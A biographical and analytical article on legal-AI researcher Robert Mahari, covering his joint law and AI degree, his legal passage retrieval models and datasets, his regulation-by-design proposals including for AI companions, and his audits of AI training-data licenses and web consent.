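# Robert Mahari: his path from a joint law and AI degree to research on AI training data

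## Education at MIT and Harvard and the making of a joint degree

Robert Mahari is a Swiss-American researcher who works on artificial intelligence and law. He studied both fields at once, earning a law degree at Harvard Law School and a doctorate at the interdisciplinary MIT Media Lab. His research includes software that helps lawyers find earlier court decisions and large audits of AI training data. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic Hires ‘Head of Claude For Legal’* (2026), the AI company Anthropic hired him in August 2026 as its first Head of Claude for Legal, a post concerned with how its AI model Claude serves law firms and company legal departments.

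### From chemical engineering to law

Mahari gave the fullest account of his early path in a March 2025 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*. He grew up in Switzerland and came to the United States to study at MIT. He was drawn to chemistry but did not want to spend all day in a laboratory, so he chose chemical engineering as the more applied version. As an MIT student he could cross-register for courses at Harvard Law School, and in his second year he took corporate law there. He liked it enough to plan a fairly conventional career as a corporate attorney working where technology, law and business meet.

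Mahari took the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, applied, and then returned to Switzerland for a year to work in investment banking and then private equity. Deals in both fields need many lawyers, and he now saw the lawyers' work from the client's side. He told Pondering AI it became clear to him that law "was not leveraging technology in any meaningful kind of way". That was a broad conclusion to draw from one year in finance, but it changed what he wanted from law school.

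Mahari never practiced law for long. His CV lists two internships of two months each, one at a Swiss law firm in 2016 and one at the American firm Orrick in the summer of 2020, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Must ‘Claude For Legal’ Head Be A Lawyer?* (2026).

### Petitioning two universities

Before he started at Harvard, Mahari wrote to Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a Media Lab professor who had published on using AI and algorithms to extend the practice of law. Mahari suggested that he might visit, since he would be nearby, and Pentland told him he was welcome. They worked together through Mahari's first year of law school, decided that the overlap between their subjects justified a degree, and petitioned MIT and Harvard to create one.

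They were asking for a JD-PhD, which combines two different kinds of training. The JD, or juris doctor, is the professional degree for American lawyers and consists mostly of courses. Harvard Law School's *Coordinated J.D./Ph.D. Program* lists the requirements. The first year is largely fixed, with courses in civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law, legislation and regulation, property, and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), plus legal research and writing. Students then need at least 52 more credits, a piece of written work and 50 hours of public service, and they have seven years from enrollment to finish. The PhD is a research degree. Harvard's doctoral students take courses, usually pass a general examination, and then write a dissertation that a committee of readers must accept. MIT sets its own rules, but most American universities follow the same broad pattern.

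Harvard already had a coordinated program for combining a JD with a doctorate. A JD generally takes six semesters, and a student in the program may spend one of those on doctoral work and use part of the dissertation to meet the law school's writing requirement. But the doctorate has to come from Harvard's own graduate school. Harvard Law School's *Special Programs* lists five standing joint degrees with American partners, all of them other Harvard schools, and mentions MIT only as a place where law students may take individual courses.

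Under the rules in Harvard Law School's *Concurrent Degrees*, students who want a different combination can arrange the second degree themselves, but both schools must approve it. Earlier students had done this with the Divinity School and the Fletcher School at Tufts University, among others. Students in these arrangements must meet the same law school credit and residency requirements and pay the same law school tuition as ordinary JD students.

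Mahari calls his arrangement an "ad hoc joint degree", though in Harvard's terms it looks closer to a concurrent one. If Harvard applied its concurrent rule to him, he completed a full ordinary JD as well as a full doctorate. In his statement on joining Anthropic, which Artificial Lawyer printed, he said that a surprising amount of his energy had gone into convincing people. He listed first the Media Lab and Harvard Law School, which had to accept that AI and law merited a JD-PhD, then lawyers, and then his computer science colleagues, whom he had to persuade that law "is not as boring as it sounds".

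### Why Pentland cared about law

Pentland was an unlikely adviser for a law student. His Human Dynamics group uses measurement to study how people behave with one another. MIT News reports that since 2001 the laboratory has used home-made portable sensors and cellphone call records to study subjects as small as a speed-dating session and as large as a city. The group calls this reality mining. People leave digital traces wherever they go, and researchers use them to work out how social networks influence decisions, the uptake of new technology and changes in behavior.

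Some of this work was already close to legal questions, with engineers studying problems that regulators face. One study from the MIT Media Lab's Human Dynamics group used 15 months of location data on 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. A second study used three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people and found that four places and times were enough to re-identify 90 percent. If these findings hold, a privacy rule that only requires companies to remove names does little to protect people. Another project tried to get people to cooperate by rewarding their peers for influencing them, instead of using the usual tax or subsidy.

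In October 2017, MIT held its first Legal Forum on AI and blockchain. In Legal Talk Network's *MIT Legal Forum 2017 The Future of Lawyers and Technology* (2017), Pentland discusses the role of lawyers with Jonathan Askin of Brooklyn Law School. He also argued that law functions as an algorithm, a defined procedure for turning inputs into outputs. MIT Media Lab's *A Perspective on Legal Algorithms* summarizes the commercial hope behind this argument, that the legal profession could start creating new business and stop being a cost center and a source of friction.

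*Legal Dynamism*, an essay that Pentland and Mahari published in September 2022, explains the reasoning behind the comparison more clearly. A legal rule, whether applied by a judge or a machine, takes in facts from society and produces an output that changes how people behave, which is supposed to bring about some social result. A legal system therefore resembles other systems that mix people and machines. Pentland and Mahari wanted lawmakers to adopt the routine that engineers use to design those systems: state the goal, decide how to measure it, test before launch, build the system so that parts of it can change, and keep auditing.

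The analogy is weakest at the first step, because an engineer usually gets the goal from a client, whereas much of politics is a dispute about what a law should be for. Pentland and Mahari accept this and leave the choice and weighting of goals to democratic debate. That division of labor seems right to me only if one also admits how much of lawmaking it doesn't address.

### Computational law and access to justice

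Mahari calls his field computational law and defines it in his Harvard University biography as "leveraging computation to analyze, improve, and extend the study and practice of law". He uses the term to cover studying legal systems, extending what lawyers can do, and designing new forms of regulation. Others use it more narrowly. The journal behind Stanford Law School's *Computational Law Report* is about reimagining and engineering legal processes as computational systems, an idea with precursors going back at least to the 1980s, when researchers first tried expert systems on legal reasoning. Mahari's definition would also include a statistical study of how courts cite one another, even if it turned no rules into software.

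The purpose he most often gives for the work is access to justice, meaning that people and businesses can get the legal help they need at a price they can afford. Many in the United States cannot. Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*, reports that legal aid organizations funded by the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of civil legal aid, turn away at least half of the requests they receive. In Boston the share is over 60 percent. These figures cover only people who asked for help, and most Americans with a civil legal problem never go to a lawyer. Businesses face this problem too. Swissnex's announcement of a talk by Mahari, *Broadway Bites*, describes rising legal costs as a widening gap for companies of all sizes.

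Mahari thinks language models suit this work because law is made of language, but he is also wary of using them for it. He told Pondering AI that justice is sensitive, that its human side matters a lot, and that "you can really screw things up".

### The thesis

Mahari brought these ideas together in his doctoral thesis, *Toward the computational transformation of legal theory and practice*, which Pentland advised and MIT dates to May 2025. Its overall aim is to establish computational law as a research discipline in its own right, and it has three themes.

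1. The empirical study of legal systems with advanced computational methods.
2. Computational tools that extend the abilities of legal practitioners and so widen access to justice.
3. New regulatory interventions that computation makes possible, especially for emerging technologies.

The second theme depends on clients benefiting from their lawyers' better tools. A firm that drafts a contract in half the time may keep the savings, and then access does not widen. Clients are more likely to benefit in legal aid, where staff and money are short and any hour saved can go to someone the office would have turned away. Glover notes that legal aid organizations are adopting AI at twice the rate of the rest of the profession. He also writes about online tools that people use without a lawyer, which can widen access whatever law firms do with their savings.

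Mahari's dissertation committee, like his subject, spanned several fields. MIT Media Lab's *Robert Mahari Dissertation Defense* lists Pentland; Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory; Dashun Wang, a professor of management at the Kellogg School of Management; and Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the European Commission's team on the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It lists no law school professor, which is a little surprising for a thesis with "legal theory" in the title.

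The date of Mahari's JD is less certain than that of his doctorate. Stanford Law School's 2025 speaker biography, *Robert Mahari*, describes him as "pursuing" the joint degree, and the 2026 version lists him as holding it. Neither gives a year for the JD. He had it by 2026 but may already have had it in 2025, since someone can finish the JD half of a joint degree first.

### The law of technology and the technology of law

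Mahari explains the purpose of his joint degree by distinguishing the law of technology from the technology of law. The first covers the rules that govern technology, such as privacy law or the EU AI Act, and the second covers the tools that lawyers and courts use. Linna starts from a similar division in *The future of law and computational technologies*. Mahari told Pondering AI that he chose the second because plenty of people were already working on the first, and he did not expect to add much that was new. Few people were building tools for lawyers, and he had just spent a year watching lawyers work without them.

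Towards the end of Mahari's PhD, large language models took off and governments wanted to regulate AI. Mahari thought the debate now had more room for somebody with technical training, so he went back to the law of technology and wrote essays on regulation by design. This means building a legal rule or safeguard into a technology so that the technology itself applies it.

His publications suggest a less tidy sequence, in which his interest in regulation predates the AI boom. *Legal Dynamism* came out two months before ChatGPT, and in it Pentland and Mahari already proposed rules against money laundering that designers would build into digital currencies. Regulation by design also does not fit neatly on either side of his distinction, because it uses technology to govern technology.

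## Tools for legal research and proposals for regulation by design

American judges look to earlier decisions, or precedent, when deciding a new case, so lawyers quote those decisions to support their arguments. Finding the right sentence to quote takes time, because the US federal courts alone have published about 1.7 million opinions. In *AutoLAW*, Mahari (2021) cites an estimate that junior lawyers at law firms spend a third of their working hours on legal research. Commercial research platforms charged $60 to $99 per search at the time, which firms usually passed on to clients.

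In his early technical work, Mahari tried to automate part of this search. The software takes a piece of legal argument and returns a ranked list of passages from earlier decisions that might support it. He first called the task legal precedent prediction and later legal passage retrieval. Finding a passage is more precise than finding a relevant case, since one opinion can run to hundreds of pages and address several arguments.

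### How a quotation becomes a training example

A model needs many arguments matched to the right passages, and paying lawyers to produce them would be very expensive. Mahari instead used matches that judges had already made by quoting earlier cases in their opinions. In one invented opinion, an employer dismissed Ms. Lee two days after she complained about unpaid overtime. The judge describes the dismissal and then quotes an earlier case, *Doe v. Acme* (also invented): "A short gap between a complaint and a dismissal may suggest retaliation."

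Software finds the quotation, follows the citation to *Doe v. Acme* and checks that the sentence really appears there. It then removes the quotation from the new opinion and stores a pair:

- Input: the judge's account of Ms. Lee's complaint and dismissal.
- Right answer: the sentence from *Doe v. Acme*.

Researchers test the model on pairs that they kept out of the training. For each argument, the model ranks all the candidate passages. Recall is the share of right answers that a search finds. Each test has one right answer, the passage the judge quoted, so recall in the top 10 is the share of tests in which that passage ranks among the first ten. If it does so for 59 arguments out of 100, recall is 59 percent. The measure is a little strict, because a different passage that would have served the judge just as well counts as a miss.

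### AutoLAW

In AutoLAW, Mahari trained a version of BERT, a language model tiny by current standards, on 530,000 examples of this kind. The opinions came from Harvard's Case Law Access Project, which has scanned almost seven million American court decisions. On 28,000 examples it had not seen, the model ranked the right passage first about 73 percent of the time and in the top ten 96 percent of the time.

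However, the model chose from only 5,000 passages. Mahari had picked those that judges cite most, which made up less than half a percent of all cited passages but 19 percent of all citations. He argued that this reflects how most lawyers work, which is probably true for routine points of law but less true for unusual arguments, where lawyers most need help.

For a test closer to legal practice, he also tried the model on a brief, the written argument that a lawyer submits to a court. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, co-wrote the 86-page brief in 2010 as the government's lawyer in a case arising from the collapse of Enron. Part of its argument was that heavy publicity before the trial had not denied the defendant a fair jury. Mahari gave the model a few sentences summarizing this argument and judged seven of its first ten suggestions relevant. The brief had quoted three of the seven,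 two more came from decisions that it quoted elsewhere, and two did not appear in it at all. He also judged seven suggestions relevant for a second brief, about the rights of a woman whom officials had stopped at the US border, though that brief had cited only one of them.

This is encouraging, but two briefs are a very small sample, and Mahari mentions no independent lawyer who judged what was relevant. The answers may also have leaked into the training data. Courts had ruled on both cases years earlier, so the data may well have included those rulings, with the judges' citations on the same questions.

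Mahari worried more about what would happen if such tools worked and everyone used them. A model that learns from past citations also learns any biases in them. It also steers lawyers towards passages that are already popular, even though law changes partly because someone cites a passage for the first time.

### Why 96 percent became 59 percent

AutoLAW came without a public dataset, so other researchers had little to build on. *LePaRD* (Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023) provided one. Mahari wrote the paper with Dominik Stammbach and Elliott Ash, both of ETH Zurich, and Pentland. The Association for Computational Linguistics published it in the proceedings of its August 2024 meeting in Bangkok.

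To build LePaRD, the Legal Passage Retrieval Dataset, the team found 15.8 million quotations of more than five words in federal opinions. They traced 4.3 million of these to a sentence in an earlier decision, which gave 1.8 million different passages. A licensed attorney checked 100 random examples. All were clean apart from scanning errors, and in 99 the text before the quotation was enough to show why the passage was relevant.

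The team then compared several standard search methods, using the 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 most-cited passages as candidates. The table gives recall within the first ten results, in percent.

| Method | How it works | 10,000 passages | 20,000 passages | 50,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words | 19.5 | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| SBERT | Matches meaning, with no legal training | 17.7 | 14.2 | 10.7 |
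| SBERT, fine-tuned | Matches meaning, after training on LePaRD | 44.8 | 38.5 | 25.9 |
| LEGAL-BERT | Learns each passage as a separate category | 47.7 | 36.8 | 25.2 |
| DistilBERT | Learns each passage as a separate category | 59.1 | 52.2 | 39.3 |

Matching words works badly because a judge's argument and the passage that supports it often share few words. For example, courts use the phrase "play in the joints" for state actions that one of the Constitution's two religion clauses permits but the other does not require. That meaning isn't clear from the words alone, so a model has to learn it from how judges use the phrase.

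The best result, 59 percent, is far below AutoLAW's 96. LEGAL-BERT, the model Mahari used in AutoLAW, scored only 48 percent here, so a weaker model cannot be the main reason. The new test had twice as many candidates, which explains some of the drop. But when the team doubled the number again, from 10,000 to 20,000, LEGAL-BERT's score fell 11 points and DistilBERT's fell seven, so doubling alone is unlikely to explain LEGAL-BERT's 48-point drop.

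Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the text each model received. AutoLAW's model received text from both sides of the missing quotation, plus extracts from the opening and end of the opinion, while LePaRD supplies only the text before the quotation. Judges often explain or apply a passage just after quoting it. In the invented case, the next sentence might be "Two days is a very short gap", which would nearly identify the passage. A lawyer who is still looking for a passage hasn't written that sentence yet, so the lower figure is more realistic. Mahari and colleagues did not run the AutoLAW setup on the new data, so it is unclear exactly how much each change contributed.

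The 59 percent result covers only the easier part of the problem, because the tests excluded passages that judges had cited only once, which make up 64 percent of those in LePaRD. The most accurate method also chooses from a fixed list of passages, so its developers must update or retrain the model whenever courts produce new precedent.

Researchers have since moved from these small models to large language models, which can rewrite a lawyer's query before the search, as in *GuRE* (2025), or predict the precedent themselves, as in *When Machines Speak* (2026). Both papers still use LePaRD as a test. Newer datasets rely more on people. *LegalPincite* (2026), for example, is built from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and includes 890 relevance ratings by two legal experts.

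### Research that lawyers can use

Mahari's field, legal natural language processing (NLP), uses computers to work with legal text. He thought it was spending too much effort on the wrong problems. In *The Law and NLP*, Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) read 171 papers that cited a well-known overview of the subject. The most common task was predicting court rulings, which a fifth of the papers took up. Only a tenth were mainly interdisciplinary, and just one was a law review article.

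Their objections to predicting judgments are both practical and ethical. A typical system predicts the outcome of a case from the facts in the judge's written opinion. But judges write their opinions with the outcome in mind, so their account of the facts leads towards it. A model that predicts these outcomes well may have learned how judges justify decisions, which is of little use to a lawyer whose case has not yet been decided. Mahari and his co-authors also doubt that courts should automate judgments at all, because a biased system could harm the people it judges and damage public trust. They see some narrower uses, such as exposing bias in past rulings or settling small disputes that would never reach a judge.

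They wanted more work on drafting and reviewing documents, on search, and on putting legal language into plain words. They also wanted tools that warn a lawyer when a later court has overturned a decision. Some of these ideas came from a survey of more than 50 senior attorneys from 17 countries attending a Harvard course for law firm leaders.

The general complaint is persuasive, but the evidence for it is thin. All 171 papers came from the citations to a single overview, and the number of law reviews citing one computer science paper is weak evidence of what lawyers read. The choice of attorneys is a bigger problem. Mahari and his co-authors ask the field to make access to justice its shared goal, but they surveyed people who run law firms, who are not the obvious people to ask what a tenant without a lawyer needs. They acknowledge that the survey is not representative.

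LePaRD is open to a similar criticism. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) lists it among datasets that have neither real queries nor targets that a person has individually verified. In that paper's dataset, the public defenders' queries average about nine words. A judge's finished paragraph gives a system much more information than a query that short, so a system that does well on LePaRD may still work poorly for the lawyers it was meant to help.

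Mahari also worked on a tool for people with no legal training. He was part of a team (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2024) that had language models write short stories to explain 294 legal doctrines. In randomized trials on ten of the doctrines, non-native English speakers understood the ideas better with a story than with a definition alone, and they remembered more later.

### From checkable answers to rules inside the technology

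In 2023, a New York lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Passage retrieval makes such citations less likely, though still possible. In an approach called retrieval-augmented generation, a system can find real passages, show them to the lawyer, and then draft text from the ones the lawyer keeps. The system can also take in new decisions without retraining.

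Mahari developed this idea with Pentland and Tobin South in "Transparency by Design for Large Language Models", a May 2023 essay in Network Law Review's *Computational Legal Futures* series. The three had already worked together on an earlier essay in the series. The phrase "by design" links Mahari's tools for lawyers to his proposals for regulators. Lawyers have a duty to check sources, which is easier when a system displays them.

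Regulation by design goes further by having the technology itself apply a rule. The term is not Mahari's own, and *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) traces a similar use of it to other scholars. His favorite example is the elevator. In an interview for the Lawfare podcast, *Robert Mahari on Addictive Intelligence, Digital Attachment Disorders, and Other AI-related Concerns* (Frazier, Mahari and Patja, 2024), he describes how Elisha Otis stood in an elevator at a New York fair and cut the ropes. Ratchets stopped the fall without an inspector having to be there.

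He uses speed limits to show how a rule could also adapt. The safest speed on a road changes with the rain and the traffic, but human drivers could not cope with a limit that kept moving. A self-driving car could. It might receive a new limit every mile, and a mechanism in the car would keep it from going any faster. Pentland and Mahari had already sketched how a legislature might write such a law:

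- Objective: fewer accidents on this highway.
- Measures of success: accidents per day and average journey time.
- Permitted range: a limit between 70 and 100 kilometers per hour.

Software would then choose the speed limit within the range. But reducing accidents tends to increase delays, so lawmakers would first have to decide how many minutes of delay they would accept to prevent one accident. Setting an ordinary speed limit involves the same trade-off, but lawmakers don't have to put it in writing. A car that cannot exceed the limit also couldn't go faster to get a passenger to a hospital in an emergency.

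Mahari's other main example comes from the EU AI Act, which places heavier duties on AI in high-risk areas such as education and the administration of justice. Whether a general-purpose model counts as high-risk can depend on how it is used. On Pondering AI, Mahari said that asking a chatbot to explain Swiss history is probably fine, but a teacher who uses the same chatbot to build an assessment tool has put it to a high-risk use without writing any code. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Smith makes the same point about an AI agent that screens job applicants. Mahari proposes that when a request looks high-risk, the model should ask whether the user is in Europe, and then either decline or turn on the safeguards that the law requires.

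This could help a small company that can't afford to have lawyers study the whole Act. But it relies on honest answers, and a user who wants to avoid the safeguards has an incentive to lie about their location. Mahari accepts that such checks will sometimes fail, but he compares giving them up for that reason to climbing without a rope because ropes can snap. That is a fair reply as long as the company remains responsible for the mistakes and doesn't treat the model's assessment as proof of compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a related system in which an "Inspector" looks for violations, a "Mechanic" tries to fix them, and the Inspector then checks again.

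### AI companions

The hardest case Mahari has taken on is the AI companion, a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or therapist. *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* (Mahari and Pataranutaporn, 2024), published in MIT Technology Review, sets out the problem. Mahari's co-author, Pat Pataranutaporn, studies how people interact with AI and, according to the Center for Humane Technology, co-directs an MIT lab called Advancing Humanity Through AI.

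The essay argues that an AI companion can produce endless material to suit one person, while social media can only show what other people have made. Users also don't have to give the companion anything in return. People who get used to this may lose the habits of give and take that human relationships need, which Mahari and Pataranutaporn call "digital attachment disorder" (their own term, not a medical diagnosis).

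As evidence of demand, they cite a million logged ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. Mahari cautioned in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that the users had agreed to let researchers record them and may not be typical, and that some were only trying to trick the chatbot into saying something rude. The figure shows that people wanted this kind of conversation in 2024, but it is not evidence of harm. The MIT Media Lab's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* describes later research by MIT and OpenAI, which found that heavier daily users of ChatGPT were lonelier. The research did not establish whether the use caused the loneliness or the loneliness caused the use.

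The essay applies regulation by design to companions in much the same way as to cars. A companion could become more charming or flirtatious if the user wants that and shows no signs of isolation or addiction. Developers could also train models to be less appealing as substitutes for people. Mahari and Pataranutaporn also suggest taxing engagement so that companies would earn less from keeping users online. Mahari later conceded on Pondering AI that companies might pass the tax on to their most vulnerable customers.

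Mahari has openly acknowledged the difficulties, including surveillance. A companion that adapts to a user's mental state has to monitor it, and a company could use the same information to exploit the user. He suggests measuring time spent on the service instead. A message could appear after six hours of use to ask whether everything is all right, or the service could lock the user out for a day or two. This approach is crude and would interrupt some users who are perfectly well, but it requires no record of what anyone said.

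Consent is a harder problem, because European privacy law relies heavily on it and Mahari doubts that a person can meaningfully consent to a relationship with a system that has learned from nearly everything people have written and can adjust itself to please. Yet he is glad to live in a society where the government doesn't tell him whom to love. If consent counts for little here, the state has more reason to intervene in the part of life where he least wants it to. He never resolves this, and told Frazier that he and Pataranutaporn had no firm answers.

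Regulators may also struggle to reach some providers of AI companions. Building a large language model is expensive, but turning an existing one into a companion is cheap, and a "fly-by-night" provider can operate from anywhere. Mahari would like the safest companion to also be the best, so that people choose it freely, but he isn't sure this is feasible.

In 2024 Mahari and Pataranutaporn complained that lawmakers showed little interest, but by September 2026 twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. Several resemble Mahari's simpler ideas. Some states require regular reminders during use, in some cases every three hours for minors (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*),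 and Oregon and Washington also regulate how companies design chatbots to hold attention (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). In September, California's governor signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, starting on January 1 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

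These laws do less to address the difficulties Mahari raised. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that California's 2025 law covers any company that offers a companion to people in the state, wherever the company is based. But a state still has to find a foreign operator before it can fine one. Many of the strictest rules also protect only children. Mahari warned in 2025 that lawmakers would focus on minors and other vulnerable groups and overlook the possibility that everyone is susceptible. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) reach a similar view in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, after comparing the early rules in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own. They want companies to owe all their users a general duty of care.

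## From legal tools to the sources of AI training data

Mahari trained his legal search models on court opinions, which anyone may copy under US copyright law. But general language models learn mostly from copyrighted text. When the rise of those models drew him back to AI regulation, he began studying, among other subjects, what data developers may train on.

Mahari worked on AI training data mainly with Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab. In September 2023 they launched the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of academic and independent researchers who audit AI training data. Data provenance is the record of where a dataset came from, who made it, how others changed it and on what terms people may use it.

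The group described its first audit in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023). According to the contributor statement, Mahari led the legal analysis and designed how annotators recorded licenses, while Longpre ran the audit and wrote most of the software. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a later audit of websites, has 49 authors, and Mahari was one of its four team leads. He again led the legal analysis, and he shared the lead on the writing and on the labels that people applied to websites. Other members collected the old web pages and analyzed the trends, so Mahari contributed more to the legal reasoning in these papers than to the statistics.

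### The 2023 license audit

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In finetuning, it learns from much smaller datasets that show it how to behave, for example by pairing questions with good answers. The 2023 audit covered 44 popular collections of finetuning data, which contained 1,858 datasets.

These datasets often change hands. One researcher publishes a dataset, a second uploads a copy to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, and a third merges it with hundreds of others. The original license can disappear or change at any of these steps.

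For each dataset, the team recorded its languages, tasks and topics, the original source of the text, the organizations that made it, and its licenses. Software gathered some of this, and OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested topics, but people traced the licenses by hand. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model, shows what each step adds:

1. The annotator collects every license listed for Alpaca on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, and in any paper about it.
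2. The annotator looks for a license that the creators gave to the data itself. A license for the accompanying code does not count.
3. The annotator records the type, which for Alpaca is CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons license.
4. The annotator sorts the terms by what they mean for a developer. Alpaca's license rules out commercial use and requires credit. If a dataset has several licenses, the strictest terms count.
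5. The annotator adds facts that a company's lawyers may want to know, such as the use of an OpenAI model, since OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models.

A developer who finds Alpaca inside a larger collection can then look up its original terms in the group's online tool, the Data Provenance Explorer, regardless of how the copy is labeled.

The team compared its findings with the licenses shown on the three platforms. The last column below is calculated from the counts in the paper.

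| Platform | No license shown | Too permissive, by the paper's count | Labeled for commercial use but in fact restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 519 (11%) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 462 (26%) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 351 (2%) |

Missing licenses were the bigger problem, and often an avoidable one. The annotators found a license elsewhere for roughly two-thirds of the datasets that had none on a given platform. They still found no license for 31 percent of all the datasets.

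The paper's figures for licenses that are too permissive include datasets for which the platform showed no license, even though the creators had set restrictions. Developers who see no license at least know to check, so the last column is a better measure of the risk of trusting a label. That risk was serious on Hugging Face. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues think the labels were usually wrong because uploaders confused the license for a project's code with the license for its data.

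All these percentages are shares of the 1,858 datasets, and five collections supply 1,711 of them. The percentages therefore mostly describe those five collections and are less informative about small, heavily used sets like Alpaca.

The team also found that licenses were getting stricter. On average, 20 percent of the datasets from earlier years were limited to non-commercial or academic use, compared with 61 percent of those from 2023. Part of that jump comes from the team's decision to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial license. The team acknowledges that this is disputed, since the terms are a contract and may not bind someone who only downloads data that another person generated.

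### Fair use and data made for training

A license matters much less if a developer doesn't need permission. In the United States, fair use allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market.

In *Discit ergo est* (roughly, "it learns, therefore it is"), Mahari and Longpre argued in early 2024 that whether copyright law allows training on data may depend on why someone created the data. A blogger writes for readers, but a developer who trains a model on the blog has a very different purpose, mainly to extract facts and general language patterns that copyright does not protect, and the blog keeps its readers. Mahari and Longpre therefore expected courts to accept most training on scraped text, though they warned that a model's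 output could still compete with particular works.

People create finetuning datasets only to train models, so a company that trains on one without permission is using it for its original purpose and taking away a possible sale. Mahari and his colleagues therefore expected fair use to apply less often to these datasets. As a sign of a market, they noted that 23 percent of the datasets in their audit had research or non-commercial licenses, and suggested that the creators might sell commercial rights. That is possible, but academic institutions made most of the datasets, and academics who rule out commercial use may not be interested in selling those rights.

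Many datasets combine material created for machine learning with material copied from other sources. For SQuAD, a well-known test of reading comprehension, paid workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about passages from just over 500 Wikipedia articles. The questions exist only for machine learning, but the passages are copied word for word from Wikipedia. Mahari and Longpre thought that copying other people's text into a dataset transforms it less than training a model on it does, which would make the copying harder to defend.

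### The rulings since 2025

The first big rulings on generative AI fit Mahari and Longpre's forecast for ordinary text. In June 2025, two federal judges in Northern California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that the companies' training of language models on books was fair use. But the judge in *Bartz* did not extend this to the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic, which later hired Mahari, agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Mahari and Longpre's article offers little guidance on the piracy issue because they deliberately left aside how developers get their copies.

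The judge in *Kadrey* also warned that a model could flood the market with competing work, and that authors with better evidence of this might win. Mahari and Longpre had mentioned this possibility only in a brief caveat.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is much closer to Mahari's research. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes Ross's product as taking a lawyer's question and returning relevant passages from court opinions. Mahari set AutoLAW nearly the same task. He used quotations by judges as training examples, while Ross used memos that drew on Westlaw's headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for each opinion.

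In February 2025 a trial judge ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use, the ABA Journal reported. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, treated the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

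Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes for lawyers, so the headnotes fall outside Mahari and Longpre's category of data made for training. Fair use still failed, so a court can reject it for ordinary editorial work if the AI product competes with the original. The memos are more like SQuAD because they were new training material that someone built on another person's text. On that point, the result matches the doubts in *Discit ergo est*. None of the three cases involved a dataset that its creator had made and licensed for AI training, so they don't test the article's main claim.

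Lawyers disagree about how broadly the Ross ruling applies. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) sides with rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of both fair use and merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Generative AI companies can also point out that they don't sell a rival legal database. The appeal covered only part of the dispute, and the trial court had not yet finished with the case.

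### *Consent in Crisis*

The 2023 audit had not covered the web text that developers use for pretraining. Websites have two main ways to object to that use. One is their terms of service, which people can read but most crawlers ignore. The other is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages) where they may go. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from a whole site:

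```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Compliance is voluntary. The format dates from 1994, and a site must either name each crawler it wants to block or block them all.

*Consent in Crisis* studied the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text corpora filtered from the web archive Common Crawl. The team took the 2,000 domains that contribute the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 in total after overlaps, and added 10,000 random domains from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. It collected monthly copies of their robots.txt files and terms of service, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

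The results are shares of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so a large site counts for more than a small one. Across the full corpora, robots.txt files restricted about 1 percent of tokens in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. On the largest sites, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year. News sites had the largest increase, from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

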